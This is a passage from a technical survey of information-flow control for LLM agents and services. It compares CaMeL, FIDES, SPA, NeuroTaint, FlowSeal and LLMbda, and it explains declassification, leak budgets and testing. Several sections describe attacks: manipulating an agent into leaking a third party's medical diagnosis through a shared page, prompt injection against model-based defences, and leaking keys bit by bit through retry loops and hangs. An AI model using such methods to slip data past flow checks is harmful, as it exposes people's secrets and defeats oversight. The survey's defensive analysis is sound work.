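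For secrets, Prudentia offers only single-call approval, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. APPA's approvals also cover a single call and leave the label unchanged. They are safer than a general exception, but they do not solve label creep, because the next call needs another approval.

### Keeping labels on stored results

Label creep gets worse when an agent remembers earlier requests. On Monday, the clerk asks the agent about the incident report, and on Tuesday she asks it to email Ada a receipt. If both requests share one conversation, the label from the incident report blocks the email.

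*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) avoids this by storing each result separately with its label. As in CaMeL, a planning model writes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. The model is given the type and purpose of each stored result, but not its contents. Tuesday's plan doesn't need the incident report, so the receipt doesn't pick up the report's label. If a plan does retrieve a stored result, the result keeps its old label. A checker then follows labels through the whole plan, including its branches, and can reject the plan before any of it runs.

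Hiding stored contents from the planning model made memory only slightly less useful. Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's tasks into series of requests and tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano, a small model. When a later request needed a result that an earlier one had stored, the later plan retrieved it 95% of the time without flow checks and 90% with them. Letting the planning model see the stored contents raised the share of completed tasks only from 62.5% to 65.9%.

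The flow checks reduced task completion far more, from 62.5% to 35.3% in the split version and from 53.0% to 29.0% in the original. About 53% of runs in the original version ended because the checker rejected the plan, usually for passing untrusted data to a tool that required trusted input. SPA sets one level of trust for all of a tool's inputs, so an untrusted message body can block an email even when its recipient is trusted. It also never lets the model revise a rejected plan, because repeated attempts could be used to search for one that gets past the checker.

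In return, the checks prevented four successful attacks in 949 runs. Writing the plan first had already stopped nearly all attacks, as it did for CaMeL. SPA keeps labels from spreading between requests, but its labels within a request are too coarse for much ordinary work. Girrens and Wang suggest labeling fields separately, setting requirements for each input, and using narrow endorsements.

### Tools that nobody has labelled

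A company that adds flow control to an existing agent may have dozens of unlabeled tools. If they all get the strictest label by default, the agent may be unable to send data to any sink after using one of them.

APPA instead uses a partial label, which consists of the label established so far and a list of sources whose labels are still unknown. Suppose the agent calls an unlabelled tool that looks up bank holidays. APPA adds the tool to the list, and the agent can keep working with the result. When the agent tries to email Ada, APPA must check whether Ada may read that result. To do this, it runs a cast, a small program that the company has registered to assign the missing label. Each cast has a limit on how permissive the label it assigns can be. If no cast exists, APPA blocks the email.

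Kravchenko and colleagues prove that this is as safe as labelling every tool in advance, provided each cast returns a label at least as strict as the correct one. A cast that relies on a model to classify data can break that condition, and the limit then only bounds the damage. With this method, an agent may also do an hour of work before it finds out that it can't send the result. Their tests did not measure partial labels separately, so they don't show how much useful work partial labels save.

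### Estimating what influenced an output

All these methods still assume that a model's reply depends on everything it has read, which is usually false. Dropping the labels of sources that had no effect on the reply would remove most label creep, but it is hard to find out which sources those are.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai et al., 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which estimates influence from an agent's logs after the run. It first checks the arguments of a tool call for a random marker that it added to the source, for shared wording, and for similar meaning, comparing against both the whole document and short passages. If it finds no match, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the call if a neutral placeholder had replaced the source. It also saves its records between sessions, so it can connect a report written on Thursday to a document the agent stored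 on Monday.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own, half of which contained a real flow. It found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Their version of FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms, but the comparison is weak evidence of how well FIDES works as a defence. FIDES blocks a call because influence is possible, and the test counted that as an error if no influence had occurred. The FIDES version also flagged nothing on four of the 20 agent frameworks, which suggests it was not observing those agents properly.

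NeuroTaint only reports flows, but other methods use such estimates to decide which calls to allow. Cai and colleagues cite permissive information-flow analysis, which gives a model's output only the labels of the inputs estimated to have affected it. This reduces label creep, but a wrong estimate can release data.

The argument for accepting that risk is that people will soon turn off a check that stops half of all legitimate work, or approve everything it flags. An estimate that misses 13 flows in 200 may protect more data than an exact system that the company has disabled. Estimates can also catch flows that an exact system would miss because a label is missing.

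The argument against using a model to estimate influence is that an error rate measured on fixed examples doesn't apply when an attacker can choose the example. Kolluri and colleagues cite a study whose attacks bypassed a combination of two model-based defences against prompt injection in every attempt, and 12 other defences with similar ease. This evidence is indirect, because those defences try to resist or detect hostile instructions rather than estimate influence. But NeuroTaint has the same kind of weakness, because the model that judges whether a source mattered reads the agent's history, including the attacker's text, and could itself be manipulated by an injection. Cai and colleagues also exclude attacks that hide data in look-alike characters.

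The objection is decisive where a company wants to leave hostile code or a manipulated model unchecked. An estimator that can remove labels belongs to the TCB, and an adversary who rewrote the unread code would write it to fool the estimator. The objection is much weaker when an estimate only adds a warning or helps a person find labels that are stricter than necessary, because a wrong estimate then wastes time but doesn't release a secret.

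### Signs that labels are too coarse

A company should record which source caused each block, because an intersection of readers doesn't preserve that information. It can then look for these patterns in ordinary work, when nobody is attacking:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The same request succeeds in a new conversation | Labels remain from earlier jobs | Separate storage for results, or a branch |
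| A call succeeds if the agent makes it before a certain read | The agent reads too early | Showing the planning model the labels and rules |
| The system blocks a fixed message such as "customer done" | One label covers the whole computation | A smaller block of code or a branch for the secret |
| Removing one field from a record clears the block | The whole record has one label | A label for each field |
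| Untrusted message text blocks an email to a trusted recipient | A tool has one rule for all its inputs | A rule for each input |
| People approve the same kind of call every time | The policy has no rule for a routine flow | A narrow release point that someone reviews once |

The last sign is ambiguous because people also approve everything once they stop reading the prompts. Someone should check a sample of those approvals before turning them into a rule.

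A request may be blocked because a label is too coarse or because the request really depends on the restricted source. NeuroTaint's question about the placeholder offers a rough way to tell which. The company can repeat the blocked request several times in a test environment, with different made-up contents in the source each time. If the agent keeps attempting the same call with the same arguments, it probably doesn't need that source, and a finer label or a later read may solve the problem. If the call changes with the contents, as when an agent pays a bill described in a file, someone will still have to decide whether to trust the source, even with finer labels.

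## Granting exceptions: declassification and endorsement

A login page has to tell a visitor whether a password is right, so its response to a given guess depends on the stored password. Noninterference forbids that dependence. Ngo, Naumann and Rezk (2020), in *Type-based Declassification for Free*, point out that a password check therefore counts as insecure until someone declares an exception, and so does any program that publishes a statistic about secret data. Sun, Tang and Chen (2011), in *A New Enforcement on Declassification with Reachability Analysis*, add online shopping and encryption, whose output still depends on the secret being encrypted.

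The invoice service's payment call needs an exception in each direction. The gateway declassifies each request by removing the tag *cust* so that the request can go to the provider. The provider's reply, "paid" or "declined", comes from outside, but the service has to use it to update the invoice. Trusting the reply for this purpose is an endorsement, which is reasonable if the gateway has verified that the reply came from the provider and concerns this invoice.

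### Four questions about a release

Sabelfeld and Sands classified releases by what the program releases, who releases it, where, and when. In Sun and colleagues' version, "where" covers both the line of code and the labels the data moves between.

Suppose the company wants its public log to show how many payment requests went out. This release answers all four questions:

```
what    the number of payment requests sent tonight
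who     the gateway, which may remove the tag cust but not key
where   one line of the gateway, which writes only to the status log
when    once a night, after the last request
```

This one answers none of them:

```
declassify(x)     returns x without any tags; all code may call it
```

The unread code could now publish the payment key with `append(status_log, declassify(k))`, and the checker would accept it. As with Cocoon's declassification calls, a reviewer would have to trace every use.

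It also matters who writes the list of exceptions. Sun and colleagues' checker compares two runs and allows a difference in public output only if the runs also differ in a value that the program explicitly releases. It takes these exceptions from the program itself, because Sun and colleagues think a developer should have the right to decide them. If nobody has read the code, whoever wrote a leak into it could also have written an exception that allows the leak.

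Sabelfeld and Sands proposed four sanity checks for definitions like this one, and Sun and colleagues prove that their definition passes three. One of these requires that turning an ordinary assignment into a release never makes a secure program insecure. That is sensible, but it means a model can keep adding releases until its code passes the checker. This is another reason to keep release points where the model can't edit them.

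### When an attacker steers the release

Naming the code that performs a release doesn't settle who controls it. Suppose a customer can type a comment asking about an invoice, and the service replies:

```
n := invoice_number_in(comment)
reply(declassify(is_paid(n)))
```

The release gives only a yes or a no, but Ben can type Ada's invoice number and find out whether she has paid.

**Robust declassification** rules this out. It requires that an attacker cannot influence whether the program releases something, or what it releases. Write *L(a, s)* for everything the attacker sees when the untrusted input is *a* and the secrets are *s*. The requirement is that for all a, a′, s₁ and s₂:

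if L(a, s₁) = L(a, s₂), then L(a′, s₁) = L(a′, s₂)

If one input doesn't let the attacker tell two sets of secrets apart, no other input may do so. For example, two sets of records might differ only in whether Ada has paid. Ben gets the same reply from both if he types his own invoice number, but different replies if he types Ada's, so the release fails the test. The service can fix this by searching only the invoices of the account Ben has logged in to.

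A checker can enforce the rule with integrity labels by allowing a release only when the choice of data and every branch leading to the release are trusted. Costa and colleagues point out that an agent policy gives a form of robust declassification if it requires each consequential tool call and its arguments to be trusted. Even if the policy doesn't check who may read the data, any disclosure then happens in a trusted context, and they assume that such a disclosure is intentional.

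The unread invoice code also counts as an attacker, so the release with four good answers fails the test too. The code controls how many payment requests it sends, so it could split one customer's charge into several requests to reach a particular total. If it can produce any of 1,024 totals, the log leaks up to 10 bits a night, enough to reveal a customer's nine-digit phone number (about 30 bits) in three nights. A safer gateway would count the entries on a trusted list of invoices due and then log only whether all of them went out, which would limit the leak to one bit a night.

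A password check also fails the test, because the visitor's guess determines what the answer reveals. A login page has to accept guesses from strangers, so the designer cannot remove that influence. The designer has to endorse the guess deliberately and limit how much a series of guesses can reveal.

### Escape hatches

An escape hatch is a release function that untrusted code may call but not alter. Ngo and colleagues tie each secret to one such function, *f*. The program receives the secret as a value of an abstract type, so it can store the value or pass it around, but an ordinary type checker rejects any attempt to look at it except through *f*. They prove that every program that passes the type checker satisfies a weaker form of noninterference:

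if f(s₁) = f(s₂), then L(p, s₁) = L(p, s₂)

As before, *p* is the public input. In their example, *f* computes whether a number is odd or even, so an observer can learn only that about the number. Their main proof covers a small language in which every program terminates, and an appendix extends the method to a model of the ML language's module system.

A hatch can also require a proof before it releases data. In a sealed-bid auction that Gregersen and colleagues programmed, untrusted code runs the auction and may use any method to find the winner. The hatch releases a bid only with a proof, which the compiler checks, that it is the highest on the auction's list of bids. Only trusted code can build a hatch. Other hatches in their work open only after a set time, or only for code that holds a particular user's authority. Their proof of noninterference doesn't cover declassification, so a reviewer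 still has to read and judge each hatch.

The invoice company could use a hatch to report declined payments to its billing team. The hatch would accept only "declined" receipts that the gateway had created, and would add each receipt's customer to the team's list. The unread code could still leave a customer off the list, but it could not add one whose payment had gone through.

### How many answers give away a PIN

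A declassifier that answers only yes or no releases at most one bit per call, but untrusted code can call it repeatedly. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits. How fast the PIN leaks depends on the question the declassifier answers.

If the hatch answers "Is the PIN less than *g*?", an attacker can halve the remaining candidates with each question. Fourteen questions are always enough to find one of 10,000 possible PINs, because fourteen answers can distinguish 2¹⁴ = 16,384 values, while thirteen can distinguish only 8,192. If the hatch instead answers "Is the PIN equal to *g*?", each "no" eliminates just one candidate, so the attacker needs about 5,000 guesses on average and 9,999 at worst. The first guess reveals only about 0.0015 bits on average, so one bit per answer is a safe but very loose upper bound.

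Suppose the company will accept a 1% chance that an attacker finds Ada's PIN within a year, and that all PINs are equally likely.

| Question | Chance of finding the PIN after *k* answers | Answers that keep it to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Is the PIN less than *g*? | at most 2ᵏ / 10,000 | 6 |
| Is the PIN equal to *g*? | k / 10,000 | 100 |

For the first question, no rate limit is practical, because Ada would use up six answers in a week and the attacker remembers old answers. The hatch shouldn't offer that question at all. For the second, 100 wrong guesses a year works out at eight a month. A limit of three a day would allow 1,095 a year, which gives the attacker an 11% chance of guessing the PIN. People also favour PINs such as 1234 and birthdays, so the limit should be lower than eight a month.

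The count has to include every guess, however it is made. If a correct login resets the count, the attacker gets more guesses whenever Ada logs in. A limit on each account does not stop someone who tries one guess on each of 10,000 accounts and finds one PIN on average. The company therefore also needs a limit across accounts. And because anyone can lock Ada out by guessing wrong eight times, the company needs another way to let her back in.

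Gregersen and colleagues build the count into the program's types. Each call to their password hatch uses one attempt, and the type of any function that calls the hatch must include the number of attempts that function uses. This limits attempts only within a single run, so a service that restarts also needs a stored counter. Garby and colleagues found a leak of this kind in CaMeL, where whether the policy blocks a run can reveal one bit of a secret. CaMeL doesn't track flows through its retry loop, so an attacker's program can fail repeatedly and leak the whole secret one bit at a time.

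### Small answers and explicit endorsements in agents

FIDES makes its exception for true-or-false answers by adding a type to each label. Types are ordered by how much information they can carry, from true-or-false values, to choices from a fixed list, to free text. A policy can then accept an untrusted true-or-false value where it would reject untrusted text.

However, these labels don't record the number of answers. Joining two true-or-false labels gives another true-or-false label, even though two answers can carry two bits. An attacker who controls ten such answers can choose among 1,024 combinations, so a policy that uses this exception should also limit how many answers an agent may act on. Costa and colleagues left constrained answers out of the version they tested because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need them, so their results provide little evidence of how safe the exception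 is in practice. Garby and colleagues object that an auditor examining a single run can't tell whether a value that passed this way was an intended exception or a real leak.

In LLMbda, every exception for untrusted data is a visible `endorse` command. Each label has an integrity part and a confidentiality part, and `endorse` changes only the integrity part. Endorsing a password from an untrusted website makes it trusted, but it stays secret. Garby and colleagues prove that secrets stay protected, except from leaks through termination, no matter what the attacker supplies or the program endorses. A bad endorsement can still do other damage, such as sending money to the wrong account.

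The theorem covers a language with endorsement but no declassification. In a system with both, endorsing Ben's comment would again let him choose whose invoice the service reports on.

An attacker gains nothing by getting a model to write `endorse` into code built from untrusted data, because that code runs in an untrusted context and the result of an endorsement is never more trusted than its context. But if the program has already endorsed the attacker's text and then builds code from it, that code runs as trusted and its own endorsements take effect. Garby and colleagues describe a wrapper that marks each endorsed value and refuses to endorse it a second time.

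A second wrapper endorses only values from a fixed list of *n*, which limits the attacker to log₂ *n* bits per endorsement. It has to endorse a copy of the untrusted value, check the copy, and discard it if it isn't on the list. If it checked the untrusted value first, it would then be inside an untrusted branch, where endorsing does nothing. Garby and colleagues have not yet proved what either wrapper guarantees.

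The second wrapper works for an email category but not for an account number, which could be almost anything. When a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the agent's only reason to trust the account number is that the user told it to. The company must decide whether users may delegate such decisions.

### A model that decides what strangers may see

A personal assistant often has to write to people its policy doesn't mention. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jane, whose agent knows about Mark's mental health diagnosis. Mark's ex-wife Emily wants to learn the diagnosis, so she creates a shared page about Mark with a blank section for Jane's notes. The agent fills it in because it mistakes the request for ordinary teamwork. In another version, Emily lists true and false claims about Mark and asks the agent to delete the false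 ones, so the remaining claims reveal his private information.

FlowSeal, a defence for language-model agents, checks every outgoing write in code that the agent's model cannot skip. It allows writes to trusted recipients and blocks writes to untrusted ones. For unknown recipients, it uses a release oracle, a separate language model that receives only the proposed text and the protected records the agent has read. The oracle returns SAFE or BLOCKED. If a write is blocked, the agent can ask the data's owner for consent.

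FlowSeal cut the share of private items leaked to the shared-page attack from 52.2% to 0.5%. Leakage stayed between 0% and 3.3% across all the tests. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. Shim and colleagues also prove that protected data cannot reach an unknown recipient unless the oracle makes a mistake, so the security of the release depends on the oracle's error rate.

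That rate could be much worse under untested attacks. The paper's threat model excludes prompt injection, yet the oracle reads text that an attacker may have helped to write. Emily might also learn from refusals. If she asks the agent to copy ten possible diagnoses onto the page one at a time, and the oracle blocks only the true one, she can identify it by its absence. By the paper's definitions, Mark's consent covers particular records, but it also moves Emily into the trusted group, to which the agent may always write. An implementation should apply the consent to those records without adding Emily to the trusted group.

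In Costa and colleagues' paper, the language model in FIDES proposes a tool call, but the planning loop, which is ordinary code, checks the call against the policy and stops if the call violates it. Shim and colleagues, who did not test FIDES, wrongly say that it leaves all policy enforcement to the model, which would make it vulnerable to their attacks. If Mark's diagnosis had a label that allowed only Mark and Jane to read it, FIDES could block the agent from writing it on Emily's page, however thoroughly she had misled the model. To stop the deletion trick as well, the policy would have to treat each deletion on a shared page as a message to everyone who can see the page.

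### Approving a release point

Asking a person to approve each release, as some agents do to relieve label creep, only moves the decision to someone with less time. A release point deserves one careful review before it goes into use, and Sesame, the system for web applications mentioned earlier, requires a signed one. The reviewer should be able to answer these questions:

1. **What comes out?** Trusted code should compute the released value from the source itself. Reject a general function that removes labels from whatever the caller passes in.
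2. **Who may call it, and which tags can it remove?** The gateway needs to remove *cust* to log a count, but not *key*.
3. **Where does the value go?** List everyone who can read that sink today, including any outside firm that receives a copy.
4. **When can it run, and how often?** Multiply the bits per answer by the number of answers in a year, across all accounts and restarts. If the total could cover the whole secret, work out the attacker's actual chance, as with the PIN.
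5. **Who can influence it?** Trace every argument, and every condition that leads to the release, to a trusted source. Count the unread code as an attacker.
6. **What is the worst value an endorsement could let through?** Assume that an attacker picks it, and check whether the program has already endorsed the data it came from.
7. **Does a model make the decision?** Find out what text an attacker can put in front of it, whether outsiders can see its refusals, and how often it fails against people who are trying to fool it.
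8. **Can the code under check change the release or add another?** If so, the reviewer has to read that code as well.

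## Testing the enforcement and finding the leaks it misses

A company can still leak its payment key even if its policy is right, its labels are correct and it reviews every release point. The enforcement code may have a fault, or the key may leak through a channel that the policy doesn't cover. Some harmful actions don't break any flow rule.

### Two leaks in LWeb's own checks

Parker and colleagues found two leaks while proving their web framework LWeb secure. In both cases, LWeb read secret data to decide whether to allow a query but did not raise the current label to account for that read.

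One leak in LWeb came from its rule for adding a row to a table. Suppose a table of disputed invoices has an account column that only the billing department may read, and a note column that billing and the account holder may read. Untrusted code has an account name in a wrapper that it hasn't opened, so it may still write to the public log. It creates a note that only Ada and billing may read, then tries to add a row containing the wrapped name and the note. If the name is Ada, the note's label fits and LWeb adds the row. If the name is Ben, LWeb refuses, because Ben would be able to read Ada's note. The code can then log whether the name is Ada, and by repeating this for every customer, it can identify the name without opening the wrapper. The corrected rule adds the wrapped name's label to the current label whether or not the insertion succeeds.

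The other leak was in updates, where LWeb's decision to allow or reject an update could reveal whether the table was empty. That is sensitive if the table lists fraud investigations. Raising the current label had seemed unnecessary because an update doesn't change the number of rows, but this overlooked what LWeb reads when it checks the update.

Random testing can find such faults before anyone attempts a proof. In *Testing Noninterference, Quickly*, Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues (2014) used the tool QuickCheck to search for programs that break noninterference on simple machines with built-in flow control. Their best methods quickly produced simple counterexamples for more than 45 bugs. Purely random programs were not enough; the tests also needed programs that exercise many different behaviours and a version of noninterference that a faulty rule violates easily.

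### Where a machine-checked proof stops

The LWeb proof took ten months of on-and-off work. It is 5,447 lines long and takes about five hours to check by computer. Anyone who relies on it has to trust the Haskell compiler's translation of the proof, the proof checker, the solver that decides the logical formulas, and the definitions in the model.

The model is also simpler than the software. Its tables have two data columns, and it adds each new row at the end, so the order of the rows doesn't depend on their contents. Real SQL databases may return rows in any order unless the query specifies one, and a database that sorted them by content could leak information. Parker and colleagues found that PostgreSQL's default order depended on when the rows were written, so their site didn't have this leak, but moving to another database could introduce it.

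LLMbda's proof covers the interpreter that actually runs, but it assumes that the language model's reply depends only on the current conversation and chance. If the provider's server used data from earlier conversations, a secret from one could affect a reply in another, and the proof would not apply.

### Whether a run finishes

The guarantees proved for LWeb and LLMbda are termination-insensitive, so a secret can still affect whether a program finishes. Closing this channel usually means forbidding every loop whose condition depends on a secret, which rules out many useful programs. People often defend the weaker guarantee by saying that a run leaks at most one bit, because it either finishes or doesn't.

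Askarov, Hunt and colleagues show in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* that this is wrong for programs that write output as they run. Their main example works like the invoice program that counted upwards in the log and hung when it reached Ada's debt. The checkers Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner accept such programs. A crash reveals as much as a hang. On a 3 GHz machine, their test leaked a 32-bit number in under six seconds. At that rate, leaking a credit card number would take about 18 days, and leaking a 256-bit key would take more than 10⁶⁰ years.

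They also prove that no program with this guarantee can do much better in a single run. After *t* outputs, an observer can distinguish at most *t* + 1 cases. If all values of an *N*-bit secret are equally likely, the chance of guessing it is therefore at most (*t* + 1) / 2ᴺ, which is low enough to protect a long random key.

### When a failed run can start again

Restarts remove this protection. Suppose that a scheduler restarts the invoice service whenever it hangs, and that the policy allows the service to keep a public counter in a file:

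```
i := read(counter)
write(counter, i + 1)
while bit(k, i) = 1 do nothing
append(status_log, i)
```

Suppose a service tests a different bit of a 256-bit key `k` on each run. It loops forever if the bit is 1 and otherwise logs the bit's position. The loop depends on `k` but writes nothing, so a termination-insensitive checker accepts the program. After 256 runs, the log lists the position of every 0, and the missing positions are the 1s.

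Birgisson and Sabelfeld, in *Multi-run security*, leaked about one bit per second this way from a program that Jif had accepted. A run can leak more if it writes public output before hanging. With up to 1,023 log lines, it has 1,024 possible outcomes, which is ten bits. The table shows how long a 256-bit key would last:

| Runs | One bit per run | Ten bits per run |
|---|---|---|
| One per second | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 26 seconds |
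| One per minute | 4 hours 16 minutes | 26 minutes |
| One per night | 256 nights | 26 nights |

CaMeL's untracked retry loop allows the same attack, because each new attempt starts with clean labels even though it depends on how the previous one ended. Garby and colleagues consider one leaked bit per run unremarkable and object only to the unlimited repetition.

One defence is to track the retry loop, so that labels carry over from one attempt to the next. LLMbda does this because its retry loop is a program in the tracked language. The labels would soon block an agent that kept failing, which is why Randori practises on made-up data first. Practising also avoids repeating a payment when a live run fails halfway. But practice runs don't trigger flow errors, so a program can succeed in practice runs and then fail a label check on the real data.

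Another defence is to limit retries. If each run leaks one bit, a limit of 100 runs per key leaves 156 bits of a 256-bit key unknown, which is far too many to guess. The limit has to count manual restarts, and the company has to replace the key when the limit is reached. This limit does not protect a four-digit PIN, which can be leaked in only 14 runs, or a key in a program that leaks ten bits per run.

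The company can also make the public outcome the same for every run. At six each morning, the scheduler would write "nightly run over" to the public log, whether the service finished, crashed or hung. Error details would go to a separate log for staff who are allowed to see both the customer data and the key.

Birgisson and Sabelfeld propose a narrower rule, under which the checker forbids only loops that depend on both secret data and data the attacker controls. It would reject the example if it treats the counter as attacker-controlled. It would allow a loop that depends only on the key, because that loop ends the same way every time and repeating it reveals nothing new. This assumes that the program stays the same, but a model that writes new code after each failure can test a different bit each time without a counter.

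*Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification* (Bay and Askarov, 2020) treats what an observer learns from a program's progress as a declassification with a limit. This suits systems that mix trusted and untrusted code. The invoice company could review its restart rule as it would any release point, by asking how many bits each run can reveal and how often runs can occur.

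Counting unfinished runs is also useful. Garby and colleagues' theorem implies that if one run in a thousand fails to finish under either of two keys, no public output can be more than 0.1 percentage points more likely with one key than with the other. In the example with the counter, about half the runs would hang.

### Timing, size and resource use

According to *Timing- and Termination-Sensitive Secure Information Flow*, attacks through timing and termination work in practice and are likely to become more attractive as other leaks are closed. If the invoice service can write its log line at any second within an hour, the timestamp alone can carry almost 12 bits of information. Publishing the log at a fixed time removes those bits.

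*AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for AI agents, lists four channels that its other controls leave open. An agent can encode information in the timing of a call, the length of its output, the decision whether to make the call, and the choice among several acceptable wordings. Labels that follow branches cover the wording and the decision to call, but usually not the timing. AgenticOS sends requests in fixed time windows, pads outputs to fixed sizes, restricts sensitive outputs to templates, and limits the rate of calls. It aims to make these leaks slow and measurable rather than eliminate them.

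Encryption leaves some of the same information visible. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, notes that whoever runs the infrastructure may still learn which tool an agent called, how many rounds a job took, and how often the agent queried a data source. If an agent calls a refund tool just after Ada's email arrives, an observer can guess what she asked for.

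Resource limits can also leak information. *PerMIT* (2026), which protects the memory of language-model agents, proves its theorems for a store of unlimited size. A real store has a quota, and an error message about a full store would reveal how much data an attacker had caused the agent to save. The guarantee therefore depends on running the system so that no operation behaves differently when the store fills up. PerMIT gives protected code no clock, but an outside observer can still measure how long that code takes to run.

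### Harms that break no flow rule

A flow policy can hold perfectly while the service does serious damage, which is how several Trojans got past IFT in the app-store trial. The invoice company needs other controls for these harms:

| What the service does | Why the flow policy allows it | What could stop or reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the wrong tax rate | It computes the amount from trusted data | A separate calculation for a sample of invoices |
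| Deletes every unpaid invoice | No secret leaves, and no untrusted data is involved | Read-only access, or a store that keeps old versions |
| Charges Ada twice | The provider may receive charges | A gateway that refuses a second charge for the same invoice |

CaMeL also failed to block the altered bill that Randori paid and the planted hotel review that TACIT repeated. Garby and colleagues conclude that these cases show a limit of flow control, not a weakness in one design. They are probably right, but the agreement between the systems adds little evidence because all three teams used the same benchmark.

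### A test procedure

The company should test the enforcement with small programs that try to leak secrets, and then test the service itself. It should use made-up customers and test keys, and repeat the tests whenever the enforcement, the policy or the service changes.

**Try each sink.** For every kind of data in the invoice policy, a test program tries to write to every sink:

| Data | Status log | Provider | New file |
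|---|---|---|---|
| Program constant | allowed | allowed | refused |
| Amount owed | refused | allowed | refused |
| Payment key | refused | allowed | refused |
| Customer's address | refused | refused | refused |
| Data from an unlisted source | refused | refused | refused |

The tester has to check the allowed cases as well, since an enforcer that refused everything would otherwise pass. Each refused case needs at least three versions: a direct copy of the data, a branch on the data, and a deliberate crash that depends on the data. After each refusal, the program should try to write a fixed message to the log. If it can write the message only for some values of the secret, the refusal itself leaks information about the secret, as it did in LWeb.

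**Unlabelled entry points should fail closed**, meaning that the system blocks data that has no label. To test this, the tester adds a new database column, an environment variable and a new tool without labelling them, then tries to log a value from each. LLMbda would fail this test because it treats unlabelled values as trusted and public. The tester should also delete the policy file and stop the program that checks labels, after which nothing should leave the service.

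The tester plants a different marked string in each source, such as `ADDR-7Q4X` in an address, and searches for these strings in the logs, payment requests, temporary files and crash reports. A match shows which source leaked. The search should include common encodings, but it will not find a key that leaks through the "retry" loop.

The tester runs the program twice with different secrets and keeps everything else the same, including the customer records, the starting time and any random numbers. A stand-in for the payment provider accepts both test keys and always gives the same replies. If the program uses a language model, the tester must also keep the model's replies the same, or run the program many times with each secret and compare how often each output appears.

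### One paired run of the invoice service

Suppose key A has 120 ones among its 256 bits, and key B is key A with every bit flipped, so it has 136. The tester runs the service twice with key A, to check that the output is stable, and then once with key B:

| What the tester compares | Key A | Key A again | Key B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the status log | 412 invoices sent | 412 invoices sent | 412 invoices sent |
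| How the run ended | finished | finished | finished |
| Time of the log line | 02:04:10 | 02:04:10 | 02:04:26 |

The service passes if the security claim covers only the log's text and whether the run finishes, but fails if the claim also covers timing. A 16-second gap could be due to chance, so the tester repeats the runs in random order. If the gap remains, the cause may be a line that pauses one second for each 1 in the key.

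To test whether customer records leak, the tester changes the names and debts but keeps the number of invoices at 412. The release point is allowed to reveal that number, so a different count would change the log even if the enforcement worked correctly.

A pass shows only that these two secrets produced the same public output with these inputs on this date. Flipping every bit exposes any leak of a single bit, but not a leak of whether the number of ones is odd or even, because flipping all 256 bits doesn't change that. A random second key has a 50% chance of exposing that leak, and the chance that ten random keys all miss it is about 1 in 1,024. Trying more random keys won't expose a leak that happens only on 1 March or only for a customer with a particular name, and a hostile author can choose a trigger that no tester is likely to try.

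## How much a reviewer still has to read: the measurements

A person using a flow checker still has to read the policy, the release points and whatever the checker cannot decide. Three studies measured this work. Ernst and colleagues timed auditors who reviewed Android apps with their checker, IFT. Parker and colleagues counted the lines that people still had to trust or review in web applications built on LWeb, and Dak Albab and colleagues did the same for Sesame. Scaled up to the 20,000-line invoice service, the results are about 10 hours for IFT, 140 lines for LWeb and 1,000 lines for Sesame, though each figure leaves out part of the work.

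### What the app-store checker caught

The best-known figures from the app-store project come from separate trials. The largest trial tested whether IFT could find malware. DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored the project and also hired the five companies that wrote the apps for this trial. Over eight months, the companies delivered 72 apps totaling 576,000 lines of code, and 57 of the apps contained a Trojan. The companies had IFT's source code and the researchers' own analysis of its weaknesses. They also saw the results for the first three of five batches and used them to make later Trojans harder to find.

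The apps came with a few sentences of description but no flow policy or annotations, so the researchers had to work out what each app should be allowed to do. The project's policies averaged 6 lines.

| Kind of Trojan | Number | Found by IFT |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden flow between Android's own permissions | 19 | 19 |
| Forbidden flow visible only with IFT's added sources and sinks | 17 | 17 |
| Forbidden flow visible only with narrower names, such as a particular website | 11 | 9 |
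| No forbidden flow | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 57 | 45 |

These counts match the published rate of 96% for Trojans that involved a forbidden flow, but not the 82% for all malware, since 45 of 57 is 79%. The 82% matches 47 of 57, so it seems to include the two Trojans that sent out data without encrypting it first, even though IFT missed them.

A reviewer who relied on the flow policy alone would have approved the ten Trojans without a forbidden flow. Four of them drained the battery, three slowed the phone down, two corrupted data and one tricked the user into tapping something hidden. One of the two that corrupted data was a backup app that swapped digits in phone numbers as it copied them.

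IFT also caught two Trojans indirectly. Their harmful behavior broke no flow rule, but it started when the phone received a text message containing certain characters. IFT flagged the branch that tested the message. In eight apps, IFT found exploitable flaws that the developers had not noticed. One navigation app, for instance, sent the phone's identifier to a server as the name of a point on the route.

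The trial provides almost no evidence about leaks like the "retry" loop. IFT leaves such branches for an auditor to judge, and none of the five companies used an implicit flow to leak data. Ernst and colleagues do not know whether the companies found implicit flows too hard to use or never thought of them.

### What the auditors read

The auditing time of 30 minutes per 1,000 lines comes from a smaller trial with 11 apps, only one of them malicious. Two graduate students who had never used IFT played the part of the store's auditors. They had not seen the apps before and did not know whether any contained malware. They worked in this order:

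1. They read the app's description, wrote down the flow policy they would expect, and compared it with the submitted one. This took 35% of their time.
2. They read the developer's written reason for each of 27 declassifications. They rejected one, and accepted it after the developer had corrected it.
3. They looked at every branch whose condition used sensitive data, which was 213 of the 789 branches. If the condition revealed nothing sensitive, they moved on. Otherwise they followed the code that the branch controlled, looking for a leak.

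The third step was often quick. Forty-one conditions only tested whether a value was missing. After five minutes, the auditors rejected the malicious app, which sent pictures from the phone's storage to the internet.

The whole job took 269 minutes for 9,437 lines, and at that rate the invoice service would take about 10 hours. But the rate ranged from 10 to 55 minutes per 1,000 lines across the six apps with more than 1,000 lines, and at those rates the invoice service would take between 3 and 18 hours. Even that range may be too narrow, because the largest of these apps had 1,547 lines and the invoice service is 13 times as long.

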